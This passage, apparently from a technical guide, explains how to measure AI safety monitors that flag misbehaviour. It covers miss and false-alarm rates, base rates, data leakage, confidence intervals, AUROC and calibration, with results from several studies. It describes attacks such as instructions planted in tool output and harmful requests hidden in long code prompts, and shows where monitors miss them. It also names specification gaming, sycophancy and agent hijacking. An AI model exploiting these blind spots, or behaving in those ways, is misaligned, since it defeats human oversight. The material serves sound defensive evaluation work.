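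To see whether training would help, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 further examples. These covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming, so the test cases in that category tested the monitor on a type of misbehaviour that was not in its fine-tuning data.

| Test cases | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
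|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety violations, code | 59% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Safety violations, questions | 17% | 12% | 51% | 17% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 54% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 62% | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| Specification gaming, code (unseen) | 49% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Specification gaming, questions (unseen) | 33% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

The researchers describe this as a failure to generalise because the miss rate on gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%. But the false alarm rate fell from 35% to 7%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 58% to about 62%. The trained monitor had become less likely to flag anything in this category, much as if its threshold had been raised. It detected gaming in code poorly both before and after training. Training on insecure code alone did make it worse, reducing balanced accuracy to 54%, with a miss rate of 86% and a false alarm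 rate of 6%.

Another version, trained only on sycophantic answers to questions, made the opposite error. It flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless cases, but missed at most 21% of the misbehaviour in any group and only 7% of the gaming in code.

The preferred response in a pair may still be harmful, because raters judged only which of the two was better. Some of the 51% false alarms on harmful questions may therefore be correct flags. In the sycophancy category, every misbehaving response ends in a wrong answer, and the method excludes questions that the model got wrong without a hint. A monitor could therefore do very well just by solving the problems itself and flagging wrong answers. In real use it would also flag honest mistakes, but the test would not reveal this because it contains none.

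Paired tests are also a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor will raise on ordinary traffic. Half of the cases are bad and each harmless case closely resembles a bad one, whereas most real transcripts look nothing like misbehaviour. The specification gaming cases are artificial too. Yang and colleagues planted the loopholes because gaming is hard to tell from incompetence in naturally occurring cases, and they present their benchmark as a complement to collections of natural failures.

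### Nine error rates for the Gemini probes

A public chatbot receives many kinds of traffic, and Kramár and colleagues measured a monitor's error rate separately on nine of them. Five of the rates are miss rates on different kinds of attack. The other four are false positive rates on ordinary short prompts, ordinary long prompts, short hard negatives and multi-turn hard negatives. The short hard negatives, which cybersecurity experts collected, include requests to explain a famous breach or to check code for flaws. The multi-turn ones are conversations that seem to be heading towards an attack but never reach one.

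The table shows the results for one prompted language model and three probes, including the one selected for further tests.

| Kind of data | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Hard negatives, short | 14.09% | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% |
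| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 19.67% | 11.48% | 3.28% | 8.20% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short | 8.58% | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% |
| Long | 6.06% | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% |
| Multi-turn | 13.51% | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 70.48% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 20.65% | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% |
| **Weighted test error** | **2.04%** | **2.64%** | **3.53%** | **6.18%** |

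Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of short hard negatives. A test on ordinary short prompts alone would make it look almost free of false alarms. Cybersecurity professionals send many prompts like the hard negatives, so the 14.09% rate is closer to what they would experience.

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts because it scores every token and takes the average. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks were built in a similar way, by placing a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code. In a prompt of that length, a 500-token request would make up less than 0.1% of the average. The probes in the table were trained only on shorter data. On short attacks, the linear probe's miss rate of 13.69% was not dramatically worse than the others, so a test without long prompts would not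 have revealed the failure.

Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average can fix this, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a million-token prompt is more likely to contain something harmless that scores highly. One such probe caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The test needed both long attacks and harmless long prompts to reveal the flaws in both designs.

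### What a single score hides

The last row of the table combines the nine rates. The formula in the paper gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 2 to false positives on hard negatives and 5 to misses. The published scores come out right only if each weight applies to the average of its group:

weighted error = (50A + 2H + 5M) / 57

where A is the average of the two rates on ordinary prompts, H is the average of the two on hard negatives, and M is the average of the five miss rates. For the mean linear probe, A is 0.775%, H is 9.805% and M is 58.8%, which gives 6.18%. A reader who saw only "6.18% error" would hardly guess that the probe misses more than half of the attacks on average.

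Each of the five miss rates contributes 1/57 of its value, so missing every long attack adds only 1.75 percentage points to the score. This low weight can reverse the ranking of two probes. The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks but scored 3.53%, better than the 4.50% of a probe that missed none. The second probe scored worse mainly because it flagged 6.53% of ordinary long prompts.

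The weights are a judgment call, though a reasonable one for a company that serves huge numbers of harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then changed it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. They disclose this and publish both sets of results. Under the earlier weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from first place to eighth. The plain attention probe comes third, although at the threshold set under those weights it misses 92.21% of long attacks.

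A weighted score is useful for setting a threshold or choosing among hundreds of candidates, which is how the team mainly used it. To decide whether to deploy a monitor, a developer needs the separate rates and a limit for each one that matters, such as missing no more than 20% of any kind of attack. None of the four monitors in the table would meet that limit.

### Keeping the data apart

A developer needs three separate sets of cases, one to train the monitor or write its instructions, one to set the threshold, and one for the final test. Splitting the transcripts at random fails when several come from the same task. Suppose each task has five transcripts, and a random fifth of all transcripts goes into the test while the rest are used for training. For any test transcript, the chance that the other four from its task are also in the test is about 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The monitor has therefore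 already trained on the same task for about 99.8% of test transcripts.

The claim for the running example avoids this by keeping all sessions on one task in the same set. Translations and rewritten versions of a case should also stay in the same set as the original, and so should both members of a pair.

In the Gemini study, such a check removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the shorter harmful requests inside them matched requests in the training data. That left 436. Without the check, about 80% of the long attacks would have tested the probes on requests from their training data with extra code around them. The study is less clear about how many long attacks it used in testing. A table of sample sizes still lists 1,718 in the test set, but nearly all of the published miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231, which suggests that the tests used 231 cases.

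For ordinary traffic, the team also took training prompts from one Google product and prompts for setting thresholds and testing from another. It set the thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested on only coding prompts. This makes the test harder and more informative, because a deployed monitor will also receive traffic unlike the data used to set its threshold.

Yang and colleagues describe a weaker separation. They kept all training responses out of the test, but they do not say whether the underlying tasks were different. The fall in the miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero may therefore be partly due to familiar tasks or a recognisable style in the synthetic programs. This problem is less likely to affect the result on specification gaming, because the training data contained no examples of that category.

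### Signs of a bad test set

A test is probably too easy if the monitor barely outperforms a crude tool, such as a word search, a rule based on length or a classifier that reads only the user's request. It is also suspicious if every serious monitor scores above 99%, or if the positives and negatives come from different models or different periods.

A monitor may have memorized leaked cases if it does much better on familiar tasks than on new ones, or if it gets worse when the names and wording in a transcript are changed. Searching for near-duplicates across the three sets catches the simplest leaks, and Gao's audit found test requests that also appeared in training data. Leaks through the language model behind a monitor are harder to find. For example, AutoMonitor-Bench takes many of its questions from public collections that have been online for years, so the models behind some monitors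 may have been trained on those questions and their answers.

A test set also becomes less reliable if a developer keeps using its results to choose between versions. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and used separate validation data to choose the best run. For one design, the chosen run had a test error of 4.5%. If they had used the test set to choose, they could have reported 2.2%. They also ran an automated search that tried about 2,500 designs on validation data, and the best designs improved less on the test set than their validation results had suggested.

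When a test set has been used too often, scores on it usually keep rising while the monitor does no better on new cases. The developer can check for this by labelling a fresh batch of recent traffic, with the same criteria and a similar mix of cases, and comparing error rates on the two sets group by group. If the results are clearly better on the old set, the developer should move its cases to the tuning data and get a new test set before making another claim about the monitor's performance.

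## Measuring error rates and their uncertainty

The developer fixes the threshold on separate data, then runs the finished monitor on the test set once. The main results are the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) at that threshold, calculated over operational units such as whole transcripts. Each rate needs an uncertainty interval, because another test set of the same size and kind would have given slightly different counts.

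### One result and its intervals

Suppose the developer of the monitor in the running example collects 300 bad transcripts and 3,000 harmless ones, each from a different task. The monitor flags 270 of the bad transcripts and 30 of the harmless ones, so the measured TPR is 90% and the measured FPR is 1%.

The textbook 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the monitor had flagged 3 of 300 harmless transcripts, the interval would run from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a rate can't be negative. If it had flagged none, the interval would be 0% to 0%, although 300 cases can't rule out false alarms.

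Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often textbook confidence intervals miss the true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with the true accuracy known for each. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval instead.

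The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of it. The standard error comes from the possible true rate, not the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero when the test finds no errors. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of 86.1% to 92.9% for 270 out of 300, and 0.70% to 1.42% for 30 out of 3,000. The exact intervals used in earlier sections would be almost the same here. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide in general, but the extra width does fairly little harm in a safety test.

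In a test with 3,000 harmless transcripts, the precision of the measured FPR depends mostly on the number of false alarms, which here is only 30. The true rate could be 40% higher than the measured one. In a week of traffic, the monitor might raise from 700 to 1,420 false alarms. At ten minutes a review, the company would need about 130 to 250 hours of reviewers' time, a range wide enough to make hiring hard to plan.

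When two monitors are tested on the same transcripts, their results should be compared transcript by transcript. Suppose a rival catches 255 of the same 300 bad transcripts, 5 percentage points fewer than the original monitor. Treating the two results as separate experiments gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the rival might be just as good. But this ignores the fact that both monitors read the same transcripts and probably agree on most of them. If the original monitor alone caught 20 and the rival alone caught 5, comparing them transcript by transcript narrows the interval to between 1.8 and 8.2 points, and the original monitor is clearly better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis whenever two systems answer the same questions, because it reduces the uncertainty without requiring more data.

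### Precision when misbehaviour is rare

The test set can't directly show what share of flags will be correct in use, because the developer chose how many positives to include. The developer has to calculate precision from the two error rates and the base rate b:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the result above. One end of each range uses the lower end of the TPR interval and the upper end of the FPR interval, and the other uses the upper end of the TPR interval and the lower end of the FPR interval.

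| Share of positives | Precision | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 98.9% | 98.4% to 99.3% |
| 9.1% (300 among 3,300) | 90.0% | 85.8% to 93.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 37.9% to 57.2% |
| 0.1% (the running example) | 8.3% | 5.7% to 11.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.6% to 1.3% |

A developer could truthfully report 99% precision on a balanced test set for a monitor whose flags will be wrong eleven times out of twelve in deployment.

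Almost all the uncertainty that the error rates add to precision comes from the FPR. In the running example, varying only the TPR across its interval moves precision between 7.9% and 8.5%, while varying only the FPR moves it between 5.9% and 11.4%. If precision is the main concern, labelling more harmless transcripts will help far more than finding more bad ones. The base rate matters at least as much as the FPR and is often a guess, so it is sensible to report precision at several base rates. If misbehaviour were twice as common in this example, precision would be about 15%.

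Discarding positives until the test set resembles real traffic, where misbehaviour is rare, wastes data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the study did this to reach an attack rate of 2%. For one detector, the resulting interval was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from keeping every case and adjusting the weights.

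Computer security researchers described the base-rate problem long before language models existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. Cutting the TPR to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But with an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

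He also thought that security officers would soon ignore a detector that was usually wrong. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and similar settings, because nobody had tested this in computer security. The arithmetic is certain, but we can't be sure how many false alarms people will tolerate.

The absence of a flag can also seem more reassuring than it should. In the running example, 99.99% of unflagged transcripts are harmless, but so are 99.9% of all transcripts.

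The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to the screening of US government employees. It considered 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an "accuracy index" (another name for the AUROC) of 0.90.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
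| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The figures are plausible for an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of spies and loyal employees followed bell curves of equal width, the looser threshold would flag about 1,660 loyal employees and the stricter one about 40. The stricter threshold would classify over 99.5% of people correctly but miss eight of the ten spies. The council called the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable, even though 0.90 was a generous assumption. The median AUROC in its laboratory data was 0.86, and the council believed that such studies overestimate accuracy in the field.

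A tool with low precision can still be useful if its flags can be checked. The National Research Council noted that doctors screen with imperfect tests, usually because a more accurate test can follow a positive result, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. In the running example, a reviewer can open the transcript and see whether the user asked for the deletion, so a precision of 8% may be workable. The same precision would be much less useful in a deception detector whose flags nobody can confirm.

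Some published precision figures assume that misbehaviour is fairly common. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, calculates a precision of 60% at "realistic base rates" for a monitor with a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. The base rate used is 8.1%, the share of rogue cases in the benchmark's test set. If one transcript in a thousand were bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 1.7%.

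*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict harmful behaviour in advance, also assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. This figure is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The target was to miss at most 25% of harmful cases with a precision of at least 70%, and no tested model achieved both. A monitor that missed exactly 25% would need an FPR of at most 2.8% to reach 70% precision. If only one case in a thousand were harmful, it would need an FPR of about 0.03%.

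### How many cases are enough

A monitor that makes no errors on a test may still have a true error rate well above zero. The fewer cases the test includes, the higher that rate could plausibly be.

If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of getting all n cases right is (1 − r)^n. To rule out a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives

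n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − r)

The inequality reverses because log(1 − r) is negative. The table shows how many cases this requires, and how many more are needed if the monitor makes one or two errors.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

When a test finds no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that a new kind of operation had no complications. They advise using it only for more than 30 cases. By this rule, a monitor that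 raises no false alarms on 300 harmless transcripts could have an FPR of up to 1%, which is 999 false alarms a week in the running example.

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on one side, while the two-sided 95% intervals used elsewhere leave 2.5% at each end. Showing a TPR of at least 95% therefore takes 59 straight hits here, compared with 72 in the earlier calculation. Either convention is fine if the developer says which one they used.

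The numbers in the table are minimums, and a monitor that is good enough will often fail a test planned around them. Suppose a developer wants to show that the FPR is below 1%, and the true rate is 0.5%. The chance of no false alarms among 299 harmless transcripts is only 22%, so the monitor would usually fail. It is better to plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

Each error rate has to be measured on its own kind of case, so three thousand harmless transcripts provide no information about the TPR. To show that the monitor catches more than 99% of misbehaviour, the developer would need at least 299 bad transcripts, and the monitor would have to catch them all. In the running example, that is every bad transcript from three weeks.

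The same formula limits how low an FPR the developer can claim for a threshold. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tuning transcripts and flags only scores above it. The true FPR can exceed r only if all m transcripts scored below the top fraction r of harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − r)^m. With fewer than 59 harmless transcripts, the developer can't be 95% confident that any threshold keeps the FPR at or below 5%.

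Statisticians developed this approach, called Neyman-Pearson classification, before anyone applied it to language models. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) sets a threshold by its rank among the scores of known negatives, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives the same minimum sample size for each of the two error rates. With 3,000 harmless tuning transcripts, only about 20 may exceed the threshold if we want 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 1%. If the threshold were set so that 30 of them (1%) exceeded it, the true FPR would be above 1% about half the time.

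### Repeated runs of one task

All these formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent. If an agent attempts one task 59 times and the monitor raises no false alarms, the developer has learned a lot about that task but almost nothing about others. Whatever keeps the monitor from raising an alarm on one attempt probably does so on every attempt at that task.

Most test sets fall somewhere between 59 copies of one task and 59 unrelated tasks. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as

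design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

where k is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 3,000 harmless transcripts came from 300 tasks with ten transcripts each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the test is worth about 811 independent transcripts. The interval for the FPR widens from 0.7%–1.4% to roughly 0.5%–2.0%, although the counts have not changed.

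Ignoring how questions are grouped can make the standard error much too small. Miller calculated standard errors with and without grouping for Anthropic's models on three common tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which includes each maths problem in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so no fixed correction would suit every test.

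One practical method is to resample whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. In the running example, a program draws 300 tasks at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all the transcripts of each task drawn. It calculates the FPR and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

This method needs a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 for a related method, and Bowyer and colleagues found that standard adjustments for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The method also fails when there are no errors, because every resample has none either. The developer can then cautiously count each task as one case. If 299 harmless transcripts from 30 tasks produce no false alarms, the upper limit is 9.5%, compared with 1% if each transcript is counted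 separately.

A prompted language model may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and averaging several runs removes some of that noise. It doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from which transcripts were in the test. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

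### Why AUROC can't replace an operating point

A high AUROC can hide poor detection at a strict threshold, as the catch rates for the probe in *AgentDecept* showed. The AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, and the low false positive rates that a strict threshold allows cover only a small part of that area. A developer with few positives may still be tempted to report only the AUROC because it doesn't require a threshold.

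The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The whole plot has an area of 1. Thresholds with an FPR below 1% occupy a strip 0.01 wide, so the TPR at those thresholds can change the AUROC by at most 0.01.

A monitor could give its highest scores to 1% of the harmless transcripts and rank every bad transcript above the other harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would catch no bad transcripts at any threshold with an FPR below 1%. In the running example, a reviewer working down from the top score would read 999 harmless transcripts before reaching a bad one. A second monitor could rank 80 of the 100 bad transcripts above every harmless one and score the other 20 at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.90, but it could catch those 80 with no false alarms.

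Real examples are less extreme but follow the same pattern. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Another detector had a higher AUROC, 0.936, but caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold that should have caught 80%.

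Privacy researchers met a similar problem with attacks meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), some attacks looked strong on average but could not identify any such text at a realistic threshold. Researchers in that field now commonly report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

### Four probes under audit

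The most detailed demonstration for AI monitors is the audit in which Gao applied the eight-field specification to activation probes. It covers four settings:

- In Models Under Pressure (MUP), the monitor judges whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- In AgentDojo, an agent has just read a tool's output that contains planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
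- In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

For each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only observable information such as text, a probe that uses activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds using separate harmless cases and the ranking method described above. If a case included several attempts, only its highest harmless score counted. Gao chose the lowest threshold that gave 95% confidence that no more than 5% of new harmless cases would exceed it, and another using a 10% limit. If there were too few cases to justify any threshold, the monitor had to abstain.

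| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: FPR | 5% limit: TPR | 10% limit: FPR | 10% limit: TPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUP, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, main probe | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, secondary probe | 0.922* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
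| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 0.874 | abstained | abstained | abstained | abstained |

*Calculated over single attempts. The other AgentDojo figures are for whole cases.

MUP and LASR show the gap between ranking and detection most clearly. Both joint monitors rank cases well and keep false alarms below the limits, but they miss about a quarter to a third of positives at the 5% limit. Neither reached the 80% TPR that Gao required. Adding activations to the text monitor still raised the TPR at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points in MUP (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points in LASR (8 to 14).

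In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. Some cases included both kinds of attempt, so the 82 cases provided 75 negatives and 38 positives.

The secondary probe, which averages activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. The 95% interval for its TPR ends at about 9%, so even with so few cases it is clearly a poor alarm at that threshold. Its AUROC describes single attempts and its detection count describes sets of ten, so the two are not directly comparable. The main probe, whose AUROC was 0.80 over whole cases, detected 2 of the 38. The MUP result is less striking but makes a cleaner comparison, since both of its figures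 describe the same unit.

At the 10% false-alarm limit, the main AgentDojo probe raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 negative cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). These excesses were probably not due to chance. If the tuning and test cases had come from the same population, the main probe would have raised 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time. The test used different tasks from the tuning data, and the threshold set on the tuning data did not keep false alarms within the limit on the new tasks.

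Averages also hid how alarms were distributed across tasks. At the 5% limit, every correct detection in AgentDojo and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the group of tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's false positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

ST-WebAgentBench failed at an earlier stage. The agent's test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but the data for setting thresholds included only 23 independent harmless task templates, and even the 10% limit requires 29. A program that never raised an alarm would have had an FPR of 0%, which a careless report might have presented as a success. Gao instead recorded the result as an abstention.

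In LASR's published data split, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, and 52 of those were in the part that Gao used to set thresholds. The effect of this overlap could only be known by checking. On the other 762 requests, the joint monitor's TPR at the 5% limit was 70.7%, compared with 71.9% on the full set, so the overlap made little difference.

Gao also found a case where detection improved even though AUROC fell. Training the LASR probe to perform well only at low false positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% limit, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse. Still, it shows that the version with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm.

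The audit has considerable limits, most of which Gao states. The MUP and LASR analyses are retrospective. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases when the plan required 40, and covered one type of attack. Both agent settings used one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on counting ten attempts as one case. With a single attempt per case, the text monitor's TPR at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used. The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often activation probes fail.

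### When AUROC is useful

AUROC is a good measure of whether a monitor's scores contain any useful signal. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses it to check that an automated safety audit can distinguish ordinary models from copies whose refusals have been removed. The same paper warns against using it to choose the model that conducts the audit. A stronger auditor did a more thorough job, but its harder questioning lowered the safe models' scores and so reduced the AUROC.

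AUROC is convenient early in development, when the developer is comparing dozens of designs and has not yet decided how many false alarms are acceptable. Because it uses every pair of positive and negative cases, it usually varies less from sample to sample than the TPR at a strict threshold, since that threshold may depend on a handful of high-scoring negatives. The developer can use AUROC to discard designs that are little better than chance. For the remaining designs, the TPR at the intended FPR is a better guide. If there are too few cases to measure it, the area under only the relevant part of the ROC curve, such as where the FPR is below 10%, is a reasonable compromise.

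## Testing whether confidence scores can be trusted

If a monitor gives a transcript a score of 0.9, a reviewer will probably read it as a 90% chance of misbehaviour, and a company may plan its staffing on that basis. Neither the error rates at a threshold nor the AUROC can show whether that interpretation is correct.

### Four meanings of "calibrated"

Developers use the word "calibrated" in at least four senses, and each needs its own evidence.

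| Meaning | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities match frequencies | Of the transcripts scored 0.8, about 80% contain misbehaviour | Labelled cases from the stated population, grouped by score |
| The threshold gives a chosen false positive rate (FPR) | The monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts | Harmless cases that played no part in setting the threshold |
| Severity scores match a rubric | A deletion that the rubric places at 7 out of 10 gets a 7 | Trusted severity labels for the same cases |
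| A language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy | When the model says it is 90% sure, its verdict is right nine times in ten | Verdicts checked against reference labels, grouped by stated confidence |

A monitor's scores can produce a known false positive rate (FPR) at a given threshold without being accurate probabilities of misbehaviour. For example, halving every score along with the threshold leaves the FPR unchanged but makes calibrated probabilities wrong. A model's confidence in its verdict also differs from the probability of misbehaviour. A model that is 95% sure a transcript is harmless is giving it a 5% chance of misbehaviour, so a tester has to convert one number into the other before grouping the scores.

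Calibration in any of these senses depends on the data a monitor is used on as well as on the monitor itself. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts. The same thresholds flagged 40%, 15% and 3% of harmless emails and tables. A fourth detector, a prompted language model, flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents but missed 80.5% of one kind of attack. Its AUROC on that attack was 0.91, so it ranked the cases well but its threshold was poorly set.

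### Testing probabilities

Suppose a tester runs a monitor on 1,000 transcripts, half of which contain misbehaviour, and groups them by score. To keep the arithmetic simple, every transcript in a group has the same score.

| Score | Transcripts | With misbehaviour | Observed share | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
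| 0.7 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point at 0.1 is above the diagonal and the point at 0.9 is below it, so the monitor is overconfident at both ends.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

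ECE = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.06

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where misbehaviour counts as 1 and its absence as 0. A transcript scored 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is bad and 0.81 if it is harmless. The average over the table is 0.19. Replacing each confidence score with the observed share of bad transcripts at that score would lower the average only to 0.184, so miscalibration accounts for 0.006. The remaining 0.184 arises because the scores don't fully separate bad transcripts from harmless ones.

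A monitor that gives every transcript a score of 0.5, the base rate in this test, has an ECE of zero, because exactly half of the transcripts are bad. That is a better ECE than that of the monitor in the table, but the scores are useless because good and bad transcripts get the same one. The problem shows up in the Brier score, which is 0.25, so an ECE should never be published alone.

The Brier score also needs a baseline. A monitor that always gives the base rate b has a Brier score of b(1 − b). With one bad transcript in a thousand, that is about 0.001, which looks very good. A useful monitor has to score lower than this on the same population.

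ECE also depends on how the tester groups the scores. If all 1,000 transcripts go into a single group, the average score is 0.5 and the observed share is 50%, so the ECE falls from 0.06 to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed. Very small groups inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gives ten transcripts scores of about 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of 12 percentage points. The tester should fix the groups in advance and publish the counts. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't use groups. It sorts the cases by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus score, and measures the distance between that total's highest and lowest values.

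The highest scores usually matter most and have the least data. In a random sample of 10,000 real transcripts, a monitor might give only ten a score near 0.9. Even if all ten were harmless, they would add only 0.0009 to the ECE. If nine of the ten were bad, the exact 95% interval for the true share of bad transcripts at that score would be 55% to nearly 100%. Collecting high-scoring transcripts over a longer period and labeling more of them would narrow the interval. If 180 out of 200 were bad, it would be 85% to 94%.

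### Confident misses

Misses can likewise have little effect on the ECE. If a monitor gives m bad transcripts a score near zero, those misses add at most m/N to an ECE calculated over N cases. The ten misses a week in the running example would add at most 0.0001, however close to zero their scores were.

Biswas proposes measuring confidence only on the attacks a detector misses. His severity metric is the average of 1 − p over those misses, where p is the detector's estimated probability that the input is an attack. Across the three detectors and four kinds of attack, the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 where there were enough misses to calculate it.

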